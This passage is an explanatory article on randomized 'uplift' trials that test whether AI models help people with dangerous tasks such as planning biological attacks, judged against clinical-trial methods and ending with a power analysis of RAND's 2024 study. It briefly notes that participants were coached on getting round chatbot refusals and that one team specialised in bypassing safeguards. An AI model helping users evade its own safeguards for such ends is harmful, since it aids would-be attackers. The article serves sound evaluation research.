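# Randomized uplift trials of dangerous AI capabilities, judged by clinical-trial standards

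## What an uplift trial measures and what it takes from medicine

An uplift trial measures how far access to an AI model changes what people can do. Researchers recruit volunteers, give some of them a model (usually a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT), leave the others with only the internet, set everyone the same task and compare the results. "Uplift" is the change in performance that the model causes. For safety trials, researchers choose tasks related to misuse, most often in biology, where the fear is that a model could help someone with little training make a pathogen. RAND, an American policy research institute, and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, each published an early experiment of this kind in January 2024. Larger trials followed in 2025 and 2026.

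Researchers still use the term "uplift" inconsistently. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, use the common label "human uplift study" but call it a misnomer, because some of these studies find that access to AI does not improve people's performance. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists conflicting definitions: a RAND paper counts any gain in human performance as uplift, the British government's AI Security Institute defines it in terms of bad actors and harmful tasks, and OpenAI has used it for the improvement of one model version over another.

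A model that gives a dangerous answer has not necessarily made anyone more dangerous. The same answer may be on the first page of a web search. The person who receives it may also be unable to act on it, because laboratory work depends heavily on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and that text conveys poorly. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) compares written instructions to a good recipe book, which does not turn its owner into a starred chef. Judging a model by its answers can also understate the danger, since a model that refuses every alarming question might still help a beginner a great deal by sorting out the ordinary mistakes that make beginners' experiments fail.

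An uplift trial aims to measure the difference between what a person achieves with the model and what the same person would have achieved without it. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues that safety researchers should study whether a model meaningfully increases the harm its users can do, whereas most testing so far has checked whether it ever produces dangerous text. Nobody can observe both outcomes for one person, because someone who has spent a week on a task with a chatbot cannot go back and do it for the first time without one. Medicine has the same problem with patients and drugs, and uses randomized controlled trials to address it.

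### The parts of a randomized trial

Suppose researchers want to know whether a chatbot helps beginners build a bicycle wheel, which means threading the spokes between hub and rim and tightening them until the wheel spins without a wobble. They recruit 200 adults who have never built one. A computer randomly assigns 100 people to each of two groups, called arms. The model arm may use the chatbot and the internet, while the internet arm may use only the internet. Everyone gets the same parts and tools and has one day to finish.

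Before the trial starts, the researchers write down the primary endpoint, the one outcome on which their main conclusion will rest. Here it is whether a participant's wheel wobbles by less than a millimetre on a gauge at the end of the day. They name it in advance because 200 people building wheels generate a lot of data (hours worked, spokes broken, confidence, neatness), and anyone who looks through enough of it afterwards will find something on which the chatbot users did better.

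Sixty people in the model arm build a good wheel and 40 in the internet arm do, a difference of 20 percentage points. The risk ratio, which is the success rate in the model arm divided by the success rate in the internet arm, is 60/40, or 1.5. The word "risk" comes from medicine, where the outcome is often an illness or a death. The two figures can give very different impressions of the same result. For example, a rise from 1% to 5% is a gain of only four percentage points but a risk ratio of five.

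Vaccaro and colleagues recommend the ratio as the main measure of harmful uplift, partly because it allows comparison between tasks scored on different scales. If nobody succeeds unaided, the denominator is zero and the ratio is infinite, which they treat as a sign of a new capability that deserves the closest scrutiny. In a real trial, an infinite ratio would need to be interpreted cautiously, because one lucky wheel in the model arm and none in the internet arm would also produce it, and that result would be almost no evidence of uplift.

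The lots alone could have produced the gap of 20 points, even if the chatbot made no difference to anyone. In that case, the same 100 people would have built a good wheel whichever arm they were in. If the researchers then reshuffled the 200 names into two arms over and over, a gap at least that large, in either direction, would turn up in about seven shuffles in a thousand. That proportion is the p-value, here 0.007. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05. Because the calculation assumes that the chatbot makes no difference, the p-value is not the probability that this assumption is true, though it is often misread that way.

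A confidence interval is more informative because it gives the range of effects compatible with the data. Researchers usually construct it so that about 95% of the intervals from repeated trials would contain the true effect. For the wheels, it runs from roughly 6 to 34 percentage points, so the chatbot helps, but the trial cannot show whether it helps a little or a lot.

### What drawing lots achieves

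If the volunteers had chosen their own arms, the keen and technically confident ones might have mostly chosen the chatbot, and they would have built better wheels even without it. Researchers could try to correct for age or schooling, but not for traits they never thought to ask about, such as patience or childhood experience of taking clocks apart. Random assignment spreads all these traits across the arms, whether or not they are measured, so the arms differ systematically only in their access to the model. The internet arm can therefore show how the model arm would have done without the model. Chance may still leave the arms unbalanced in any single trial, and the p-value and confidence interval account for this.

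Randomization does not make up for a small sample. If the wheel trial had only 20 people in each arm, with 12 successes in the treatment arm and 8 in the control arm, the difference would still be 20 points and the risk ratio 1.5. But chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in three, and the confidence interval would run from about 10 points worse to 50 points better.

Random assignment does not make the task realistic. Success in a prepared setting, with the right materials supplied, is only limited evidence that people would succeed elsewhere. Methodologists distinguish three kinds of validity. Internal validity concerns whether the model caused the difference between the arms, construct validity whether the endpoint captures the ability that the researchers care about, and external validity whether the finding carries over to other people and settings. Random assignment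 secures internal validity, provided that the researchers carry it out properly and people in the internet arm do not secretly use a chatbot. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, a trial can be internally valid and still support no claim about human capability if its outcome measure is poor.

The meaning of an uplift estimate also depends on what the comparison group uses. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours to make a piece of machine-learning code run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This is a properly randomized estimate of one model's advantage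 over the other, but it doesn't measure either model's uplift over working without AI, because every participant used one of the models.

### Benchmarks and red-teaming

Most safety testing of AI models involves no trial. *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, lists controlled trials alongside two methods that are more common, benchmarks and red-teaming. A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks that testers give the model and usually score automatically. It is cheap and repeatable, and it ranks models well. In red-teaming, testers act as adversaries and probe a model for harmful abilities or for ways around its safeguards.

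A benchmark given only to a model measures what the model knows. It does not show whether a person using the model would ask the right questions, recognise wrong answers or manage the hands-on work. The same questions can measure uplift, at least on that test, when people answer them with and without the model. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) gave human novices eight existing benchmarks, several of them in virology and molecular biology.

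Red-teaming involves people, often skilled ones, but it usually lacks a comparison group. Vaccaro and colleagues object that exercises tend to stop once harmful content appears, before anyone has checked whether a user could act on it, and that the reports rarely show what a motivated person could have done with an ordinary web search. RAND called its 2024 experiment a red-team study even though it had a control group, so the Frontier Model Forum lists it under both red-teaming and uplift studies.

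### Why developers and governments want the evidence

Until about 2025, developers could reasonably do without uplift trials. A model that did worse than biologists on biology questions was unlikely to turn a novice into a capable biologist, so a low score was decent grounds for reassurance. A high score is not equally good grounds for alarm, because users may not be able to apply what the model knows. This mattered little while scores were low, but early in 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. One of the researchers behind a 2025 laboratory trial with 153 novices notes in an essay on the METR site that models now beat experts on most such benchmarks, which can therefore no longer rule out the risk. High scores may not establish the risk either, since the novices with AI in that trial did not do significantly better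 across the core tasks taken together.

Developers also use uplift in their safety frameworks, which are published policies on which abilities would make a model too dangerous to release without special protection. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two thresholds in biology and chemistry. A model reaches "High" if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. A model reaches "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can carry out the whole process itself when connected to laboratory equipment. OpenAI must have strong safeguards before releasing a model that reaches High, and if a model reaches Critical, it must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

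The "High" threshold is in effect a claim about uplift, and a trial is the most direct way to check it. But the wording does not define how much assistance is meaningful, so a trial could find a risk ratio of 1.5 with a narrow confidence interval and still leave unclear whether the model meets the threshold. OpenAI does not require a trial for each model. It relies on automated tests for routine releases and lists laboratory studies among the "deep dives" that its safety advisers can request when they want more evidence. The company can also classify a model as High as a precaution. It did this for ChatGPT Agent in biology because the model might meaningfully help novices, according to the biosecurity analysis in NTI's *Risky Business*. These thresholds may change. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company said in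 August 2026 that the framework no longer fits the systems it is building.

Other developers have made similar pledges. Vaccaro and colleagues quote Anthropic's pledge to identify models that "significantly help" people to deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and Google's pledge to track assistance with major cyberattacks. They complain that each company tests its pledge with its own tasks and scoring, so nobody can compare the results.

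Governments also rely on evaluations. The European Union's AI Act mandates them for the most advanced models, and laws in California and New York require developers to report publicly on theirs. But Paskov and colleagues observe that the usual methods mostly compare AI systems with each other and provide little information about how they affect users. Some public bodies have started to pay for trials. The UK AI Security Institute commissioned the trial in RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, in which 157 people, half of them with AI tools, attempted cybersecurity challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works on pandemic prevention, have jointly funded a large laboratory study of novices.

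The literature is still small. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 people who run such studies and discussed 16 studies with them. Six of the studies were in biology, and all but one of the 16 were randomized. They ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. Three will probably never be published, for security or commercial reasons. Evidence about experts is especially hard to get because, according to the METR essay, teams of experts are harder to recruit than novices, and success is harder to define when the task is to produce something new.

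### Two differences from a drug trial

A company testing a drug hopes to find an effect. If its trial is too small or too sloppy to detect one, the drug normally stays off the market, so the company has a strong reason to run a trial that can detect it. An uplift trial tests for a harm that everyone, including the developer, hopes is absent. Finding no harm favours release, and a weak trial is more likely to produce that result. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore want the field to reverse the usual priorities of behavioural science, where avoiding false alarms comes first. Missing a model that helps a malicious user past a catastrophic threshold would do far more harm than raising an alarm over a harmless one. Medicine also looks for harms, in the form of side effects, but a drug's main trial is seldom designed primarily to detect them.

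The other difference is the endpoint. A trial of a heart drug can count heart attacks, but an uplift trial cannot count biological attacks or let participants try to make a weapon, so researchers must use a harmless task that resembles part of the dangerous one. This task is similar to a surrogate endpoint in medicine, such as blood pressure, which a trial may measure because strokes take years to accumulate. Doctors can check the surrogate by later counting the strokes, and they have sometimes found that a drug improved a surrogate without helping patients. Uplift researchers cannot check whether success at the harmless task predicts success at making a weapon.

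## The standards critics and trial methodologists set

### What critics of AI's reliability have asked for

Several well-known critics of AI's reliability want developers to test their systems roughly as drug companies test medicines, though they disagree about what the tests should show. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, recommended to the US Senate "something analogous to clinical trials for new medicines" for AI systems that companies deploy on a large scale (Marcus, 2023, *Replies to Senate Queries*). A company would submit a safety case, which is an evidence-backed argument that the system is safe enough to release. Outside experts would evaluate it and could demand more data, much as journal referees do. Small research deployments would need little more than registration. GeekWire reports that at a public event in 2024, Marcus said approval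 modeled on that of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American drug regulator, would be for new forms of AI with considerable risks.

These proposals are more about who should judge the evidence than how to produce it. Marcus became more specific after OpenAI published its January 2024 experiment, whose statistics he thought were wrong. He called for a follow-up with more experts and a single preregistered test, which the researchers would publicly commit to before seeing any results. He also called peer review essential for safety-critical questions and complained that journalists treat company white papers as if they were peer-reviewed.

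Eric Topol, a cardiologist at Scripps Research in California, wants large language models tested in medical care itself before doctors rely on them for diagnosis or treatment. In *The Paradox of Medical AI Implementation* (2026), he calls for large prospective studies, which researchers set up before the outcomes occur. The studies should ideally be randomized, and independent judges should assess what happened to the patients. For the earlier generation of medical AI, researchers have run 44 randomized trials of software that helps doctors spot polyps during a colonoscopy, and one trial of AI in breast screening enrolled more than 100,000 women. Most of the evidence for large language models comes from written case studies, simulations and actors playing patients. *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers 8,532 registered trials of medical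 AI and reports almost no prospective evaluation of generative systems.

Topol and Marcus differ on publication. Topol complains that the model tested is out of date by the time a peer-reviewed paper appears, so he wants researchers to post preprints quickly. They can still go through peer review afterwards, but a developer deciding whether to release a model will usually have only the unreviewed version.

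Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that testing a model can settle whether it is safe. *AI safety is not a model property*, their 2024 essay, argues that misuse depends on context the model lacks. A phishing email, for example, is an ordinary email with a malicious link. They want evaluators to measure marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond existing tools, and they credit OpenAI's experiment with comparing the model to the internet. But they object that a few hours of looking up information leaves out the laboratory, materials and equipment. They think the main question is whether AI can help an attacker obtain those.

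Narayanan and Kapoor also want third parties to lead such tests, because a developer whose own strongest attack worked would have to admit to releasing a dangerous product. But they are wary of outsiders too. They point out that much of the early evidence on biological risk came from groups funded by a few organisations in effective altruism, a philanthropic movement much concerned with AI risk.

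*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) calls for analysis of the whole chain from a malicious idea to a release, and for experiments with clear control variables and high ecological validity (conditions close to real life). Three of the four experiments on access to information that it reviewed involved the same contractor, Gryphon Scientific, so agreement among those three is weaker evidence than agreement among three unconnected teams. Its finding that language models posed no immediate biological risk rests largely on GPT-4, Claude 3 and older models, so it may not apply to current ones.

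Kapoor has since defended a kind of test that would fail almost every clinical standard. In *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) propose giving an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself using software tools) one long real-world job and studying its logs. In their first experiment, which had a sample size of one and no comparison group, an agent built a simple iPhone app and got it into Apple's store for about $1,000, with one error that a person had to fix. They argue that such tests give early warning, because what an agent can do today under favourable conditions may soon be routine, and an average over many ordinary runs could hide that ability.

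This is a serious challenge to randomized trials, which usually estimate an average. If one capable attacker is enough for a catastrophe, as Marcus also argues, the average participant may be the wrong person to study. But one success with a model cannot show that the person needed the model, so a striking demonstration is a good reason to run an uplift trial rather than skip it.

Inioluwa Deborah Raji, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has studied how trials of AI go wrong. In *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, Raji and Liu (2025) re-examine a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which one judge decided whether to detain defendants before trial. The judge saw an algorithm's risk score in even-numbered cases and none in odd-numbered ones. The standard analysis assumes that a score in one case doesn't affect the judge's decision in another. But people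 like to be consistent, so a judge who sees a score in only half the cases may ignore it in all of them.

In a simple version of Raji and Liu's model, the judge follows the scores only if the share of cases that come with one exceeds some threshold. If the threshold is 60%, a trial that provides scores in half the cases will find no effect, yet a court that adopts them for every case will get the full effect. The judge may also stop following the scores if the algorithm labels too many people high-risk or is wrong too often. Most uplift trials assign people, not cases, to have AI or not, which avoids the first problem. Trust still matters, because someone who has a chatbot for one afternoon and notices an early mistake may give up on it, while a person with a month would learn when to believe it.

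In *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) draw lessons from safety testing in other industries. They point out that drug testing continues after approval. An American database of vaccine side effects helped reveal heart inflammation after Covid-19 vaccination, and health officials changed their dosage advice for young men. Such monitoring suits harms that build up in ordinary use, but it is a weak backstop against biological misuse, where the first reported harm could be a catastrophe.

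In the talk *What Autonomous Vehicle Failures Can Tell Us About Engineering Safety-Critical AI*, Missy Cummings (2025), who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, presented driverless-car crashes as evidence of gaps in testing, with lessons for certifying any safety-critical system that contains AI. IEEE Spectrum's *What self-driving cars tell us about AI risks* similarly argues that testing should take place mostly in the real world, and that companies will cut corners without regulation and clear standards. Uplift researchers can follow the advice about real-world testing only loosely, because they have to use harmless tasks.

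### The clinical documents

None of these critics fully specifies a trial. Medical researchers have come much closer, in guidelines they have revised over decades. SPIRIT covers the protocol, the plan researchers write before a trial starts, and CONSORT covers the report they publish at the end. SPIRIT 2025 lists 34 items for a protocol to address, including the primary endpoint, the reasons for the sample size, the method of random assignment, the analysis plan and blinding (keeping people from knowing who is in which arm). CONSORT 2025 has 30 items and a diagram showing how many people entered each arm, dropped out and were included in the analysis. By comparing a trial's protocol with its report, a reader can check whether the researchers changed their primary endpoint after they saw the data.

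Trials of AI need extra checklist items because an AI system is a less stable treatment than a drug. *Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research* (2026), comparing AI with medicines more generally, points out that a drug has a fixed chemical composition, while an AI system may change through updates, retraining or a new setting. Two extensions from 2020 partly address this. CONSORT-AI adds 14 items, including the system's version, how people interacted with it and what errors it made. SPIRIT-AI covers trial plans, including what researchers will do if the developer updates the system during the trial. Both extensions predate ChatGPT, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* objects that they assume a medical setting and a treatment that stays the same.

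A team can comply with every item and still run a bad trial. It could honestly report that it recruited eight people, blinded nobody and chose its endpoint because it was easy to score. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) gives the example of a trial in which AI-written summaries save doctors time on paperwork. Randomization can establish that the summaries saved time, but not that they kept the clinical meaning of the notes, because nobody measured that. The result also applies only to the model, staff and working routine tested together. In an uplift trial, that combination includes the model's version, whether its refusals were switched on, and how much practice the participants had.

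Researchers also don't reliably follow the checklists. Harvard AIM's *AI in randomized clinical trials* describes a review of 41 trials that compared medical AI with standard care, none of which met every CONSORT-AI item. *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (Han, Acosta and colleagues, 2024) later found that 70 of 86 trials reported a positive result on their primary endpoint. The tools may have been mostly good, or trials with disappointing results may not have been published. Readers can tell which only if researchers register every trial at the start.

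The document closest to a design standard is ICH E9, which drug regulators and manufacturers agreed in 1998 through the International Council for Harmonisation. Its statistical principles include separating confirmatory trials from exploratory ones and normally analysing participants in the arm to which they were assigned, whatever they went on to do. A 2019 addendum introduced the estimand, a precise statement of the effect a trial is meant to estimate. Researchers define it by specifying the population, the treatments they are comparing, the outcome, the summary measure (such as a difference in percentages) and how they will handle events after assignment that complicate the result.

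The last of these matters a lot for uplift. In the bicycle-wheel example, 60 of 100 people with a chatbot built a good wheel and 40 of 100 without one did. Suppose that 20 people in the model arm never opened the chatbot. If the researchers want the effect of giving people access, they count everyone and get 20 percentage points. If they want the effect on people who would use the chatbot when offered it, they can reason that the offer did nothing for the 20 who ignored it. The other 80 then account for the whole difference, so the effect among them is 20 divided by 0.8, or 25 points. (This assumes that nobody in the internet arm used a chatbot.) Both figures are correct, but a determined attacker would open the chatbot, so the larger one is arguably closer to what a safety team needs to know. Researchers who wait until after the trial to choose between these effects can pick whichever number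 they prefer.

### Carrying the standards over

The simplest way to raise the standard of uplift trials would be to adopt the medical documents as they are, though they don't cover some of the hardest decisions in an uplift trial, such as how skilled participants should be at using chatbots. Researchers would write a SPIRIT protocol, state their estimand when they preregister, and include every CONSORT item in the final paper. The medical standards are relevant because both fields produce safety evidence for policymakers, and they have held up through decades of debate and use.

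The 33 guidelines in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* are meant to fill such gaps. They say researchers should give the control group the same interface as the model arm, with the AI features disabled, so that the benefits of a better screen layout are not credited to the model. Researchers should also log whether people used the AI they were given, and whether the control group used any. They should report blinding separately for participants, staff, assessors and analysts, and remove identifying details from written answers before anyone grades them. They should disclose any money or free access provided by the company whose model is being tested.

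The framework also includes a template for conclusions. For the wheel trial, it would produce a statement such as "Among adults who had never built a wheel, assignment to a chatbot and the internet raised the one-day success rate by an estimated 20 percentage points (95% confidence interval 6 to 34) compared with the internet alone." A claim that researchers cannot put into this form probably goes beyond their evidence. "The model provides at most mild uplift" would need a population, a comparison, a numerical estimate with its interval, and a time period to fit the template.

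The framework ranks studies' openness by whether researchers disclose what they did, share the materials, and have an independent party verify them. Each step builds on the one before, which is a problem for biology because publishing the participants' tasks and chat logs could be dangerous. A sensible adaptation would let an outside auditor inspect hazardous material in confidence.

The paper acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines produces better studies. It also rejects a lighter version for teams with less money, arguing that strength in one area cannot make up for a gap in another. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) sets a different priority, recommending that future studies concentrate on how AI helps people instead of primarily on statistical significance. Knowing how a model helps is useful for designing safeguards,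 and the guidelines themselves call for interviews and chat logs. But developers also need to know how much it helps, because release decisions depend on that.

### The threshold of 0.005

Under the most contentious guideline, researchers should require a p-value below 0.005, a tenth of the usual 0.05, for a new claim that AI causes some effect. The reasoning is that the field is young, researchers have many ways to analyse their data, and an early false positive could set a bad precedent. The guideline allows a looser threshold for direct replications and for preregistered trials with more than 1,000 people per group. It also treats p-values as a scale of evidence, from suggestive to very strong, so a result that misses the threshold still counts as some evidence.

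The wheel trial's p-value of 0.007 would not meet the stricter threshold of 0.005. If the chatbot raises the success rate from 40% to 60%, a trial with 100 people in each arm has roughly an 80% chance of reaching 0.05 but only about a 50% chance of reaching 0.005. Raising the latter chance to 80% would take about 160 people per arm. The guidelines tell researchers to recruit enough people for the stricter threshold and, if they have no better estimate, to plan for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's scores vary). An 80% chance of detecting an effect that size at the stricter threshold requires roughly 330 to 590 participants in total. The 16 studies whose researchers gave interviews about their methods had a median of 110 participants.

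A strict threshold protects against false alarms, but in a safety test, missing a danger is the more serious error. The guidelines cover trials of any AI system on any task, including ones in offices and schools, where exaggerated claims of benefit are the more obvious worry. For dangerous capabilities, 0.005 is a reasonable threshold for announcing that a model has been shown to cause uplift, but treating a failure to reach it as proof of safety would let any team clear a model by recruiting too few people. The guidelines do not recommend this. They warn that a non-significant result does not imply the absence of an effect, and they suggest equivalence testing, in which researchers fix in advance the largest effect they would regard as unimportant and then check whether the data rule out anything bigger.

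### Questions to ask of an uplift trial

The demands of the critics and the methodologists overlap enough to yield a short checklist:

1. How small an effect could the trial reliably detect, and did the researchers work this out before they recruited anyone?
2. Did they name one primary endpoint and preregister it with an analysis plan?
3. What could the comparison group use, and did anyone check that its members stayed away from AI models?
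4. Did the people who scored the work know which arm it came from? Did the analysts?
5. Which parts of the dangerous activity does the task represent, and did participants have the skills, time and model access that a real attacker might have?
6. Does the analysis follow the plan, keep people in their assigned arms and deal properly with multiple outcomes?
7. Do the conclusions take account of the whole confidence interval, including the largest effect that the data leave open?
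8. Can outsiders check the protocol, data and code, if necessary in confidence, and who paid for the trial, ran it and decided what to publish?

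## Sample size and statistical power: the RAND experiment

The RAND experiment of January 2024 had 45 participants, but its main result compares only eight attack plans with four. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) tested whether the chatbots of summer 2023 would help a terrorist group or similar actor plan a biological attack. They found no statistically significant difference between teams with and without a chatbot. How reassuring that is depends on how small a difference the experiment could have detected.

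### Twelve teams in four scenarios

The researchers wrote four scenarios, each with a fictional attacker, a location, a target population and a set of resources. The attackers were a doomsday cult, a domestic terrorist group, a terrorist faction trying to destabilise a region, and a private military company. Three teams of three people worked on each scenario. One team had only the internet, while the other two also had a chatbot, either model A or model B (the researchers did not name the products). The researchers randomly assigned each team a scenario and a kind of access.

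Each team had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per member, to write a detailed operational plan. Nobody did any laboratory work. Each team was supposed to include a strategist, someone with experience in biology and someone used to working with language models. All teams received a short guide to chatbots, with advice on prompting and getting round refusals.

Eight experts judged the plans, four on biology and four on security. Two worked for RAND and two for Gryphon Scientific, the contractor that also supplied 18 of the 45 participants. The experts scored plans from 1 (entirely unworkable) to 9 (flawless) using the Delphi method, a structured way of pooling expert opinion. Each expert first scored the plans alone. At a two-day meeting, the expert who had given a plan its lowest score explained why, the expert who had given the highest did the same, and then the others added anything new.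 Everyone then submitted a final score.

The primary measure was viability, the geometric mean of a plan's biological and operational scores (the square root of their product). This penalises lopsided plans, which is sensible because an attack needs both parts to work. In the third scenario, the team with model A scored 1.25 for biology and 4.50 for operations, which gives a geometric mean of 2.37, compared with an ordinary average of 2.88.

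The twelve viability scores were:

| Scenario | Internet only | Internet and model A | Internet and model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

The eight teams with a chatbot averaged 3.30, which is 0.22 points below the internet-only teams. Chance alone could easily produce a gap of that size (p = 0.64). Model A's teams scored 0.12 points higher than the internet-only teams (p = 0.87), and model B's scored 0.56 points lower (p = 0.25).

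Three extra teams, all with a chatbot, worked on the third scenario. Two "crimson cells" had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models. They scored 2.12 and 1.25, the third-lowest and lowest results of all 15 teams. The researchers added the other team, the "black cell", after noticing the original teams were struggling to get useful answers. Its members were skilled at bypassing a chatbot's safeguards but had no background in biology or operations.

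The black cell scored 5.24, the highest result. But it started and finished late, so only four experts scored its plan, and they never discussed it at the meeting. The other plans' scores fell by more than half a point on average after discussion. A similar drop would have put the black cell second, behind the team with model A in the second scenario. Its members' skill with chatbots doesn't seem to explain the result. Mouton and colleagues concluded from the chat logs and from talking to the members that the biological part of the plan came mostly from diligent reading of the academic literature.

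None of these three teams had an internet-only counterpart with similar skills, so their results cannot show how much a chatbot helps novices or expert users. The main analysis rightly leaves them out.

### Power and the minimum detectable effect

Statistical power is the probability that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if that effect exists. Medical researchers normally calculate it before recruiting anyone. *Empowering Clinical Trial Design through AI* (2025) explains that a trial of the wrong size can give incorrect results, waste resources and raise ethical concerns. A drug trial that is too small exposes patients to risk with little chance of showing whether the drug works. An uplift trial that is too small poses less danger to its participants, but it can miss a real effect and leave the developer falsely confident that its model doesn't endanger other people.

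Power depends on the standard error, which measures how much the estimated difference would vary from one repetition of the trial to the next. For a difference between two averages, it is

SE = √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the scores in the two arms, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of independent results. More variable scores raise the standard error, and more results lower it.

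In a large trial, an estimate is significant at the usual 0.05 level if it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. Suppose the true effect is exactly 1.96 standard errors. Estimates scatter around the truth, so about half of all such trials would produce one that falls short, and the researchers would report no significant difference. To miss only 20% of the time, the true effect must be another 0.84 standard errors away from zero. The smallest true effect that a trial has an 80% chance of detecting is therefore

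Minimum detectable effect = (1.96 + 0.84) × SE = 2.8 × SE

Small trials need larger multipliers, because a handful of results gives only a rough idea of how variable the scores really are.

The standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size. Detecting an effect half as large therefore takes four times as many participants, and detecting one a tenth as large takes a hundred times as many.

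### The arithmetic for RAND's teams

The published team scores are enough to work out what the RAND experiment could detect. The variance (the square of the standard deviation) is 0.340 among the four internet-only teams and 0.990 among the eight teams with a chatbot. This gives

SE = √(0.340/4 + 0.990/8) = √(0.0850 + 0.1237) = 0.457

Dividing the difference of −0.2225 by 0.457 gives −0.49, which matches the test statistic in RAND's report.

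With so few teams, the multiplier for significance rises from 1.96 to about 2.245, and the multiplier for 80% power rises from 0.84 to about 0.88. The 95% confidence interval is −0.2225 ± (2.245 × 0.457), or roughly −1.25 to +0.80 points. The minimum detectable effect is (2.245 + 0.88) × 0.457, or about 1.4 points.

On RAND's scale, a score of 3 means significant flaws that need substantial revision, 4 means multiple flaws, and 5 means several modest ones. The internet-only teams averaged 3.5. For the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect, a chatbot would have had to raise the average to about 4.9. That increase, from a plan with serious flaws to one with modest flaws, is around 1.6 times the standard deviation of the teams' scores.

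Mouton and colleagues concede that their null result may be due to the small sample. They also write that the sample could have detected a change of about 1.0 point, but this overstates the experiment's power. An observed difference of about 1.0 would have been just large enough to reach significance, so if the chatbots truly improved plans by 1.0 point, an experiment of this size would miss the effect about half the time.

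They add that detecting a difference of 0.22 would require a sample ten times as large. But with ten times as many teams, the standard error would fall to 0.144, and a true difference of 0.22 would reach significance only about one time in three. For an 80% chance of detecting it, the study would need about 33 times as many teams, or nearly 400.

Someone deciding whether to release a model might need to detect a change of half a point or a full point on this scale, but not one as small as 0.22 points. If the scores remained as variable as they were and the arms were equal in size, detecting a full point reliably would take about 28 teams, and detecting half a point would take about 100. With three members per team working up to 80 hours each, the 100-team experiment would require up to about 24,000 hours of work. The RAND experiment used at most 2,880, not counting the extra teams.

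Power describes what a trial was likely to detect before anyone saw the data, so it doesn't replace the confidence interval. The upper limit of RAND's interval is +0.80, which is evidence against an average gain of a full point, even though the experiment had only a 50% chance of detecting one. The limit is that low because the estimate happened to be negative. But it also depends on pooling the two chatbots. For model A alone, the interval runs from about −1.8 to +2.0, because it compares only four teams with four others. The data are therefore compatible with model A improving plans by two points, and an attacker could choose the more helpful chatbot.

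The estimate is also fragile because each internet-only team makes up a quarter of the control arm, whereas one team would hardly matter in a comparison with hundreds. Dropping the second scenario's internet-only team, which did unusually well, changes the difference from −0.22 to +0.04. Dropping the fourth scenario's internet-only team instead changes it to −0.40. That team's score is somewhat doubtful, since its members spent the first page of their plan disputing the scenario's premise.

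Matthew Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, pointed out that the same difference in scores could have been statistically significant with many more participants. He is right in general, but RAND's difference was in the unexpected direction, so a much larger experiment with the same averages would have shown that chatbots made the plans worse. The better reason to want more teams is that the true effect may be quite different from the one these 12 teams produced.

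Low power also inflates the estimates that do reach significance. Suppose the chatbots really improved plans by half a point. An experiment like RAND's would have about a one-in-six chance of a significant result, and would get one only if it estimated the improvement at more than a full point, over twice the true effect. Some small trials of a model can therefore miss a real effect while others exaggerate it.

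### Why the team is the unit of analysis

Reviewers have sometimes described the RAND study as larger than it was. Peppin and colleagues, for example, list its sample size as 45, which counts everyone who took part, including the nine people in the extra teams. But each team wrote one plan and received one score, so the 36 people in the main comparison provided 12 results.

Counting each person separately would make the experiment look far more precise than it was. If an analyst entered each team's score three times, once for each member, the averages would stay the same but the confidence interval would shrink to about −0.7 to +0.3. The analyst would seem to have ruled out all but a trivial benefit without collecting any new information. Counting each judge's score separately would be the same mistake. Eight experts scored each of the 12 plans, producing 96 scores, but the extra judges only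 make each plan's score more reliable and don't show how another team would have done.

When people work in groups but produce individual results, the loss is usually smaller. Statisticians estimate the effective sample size as

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

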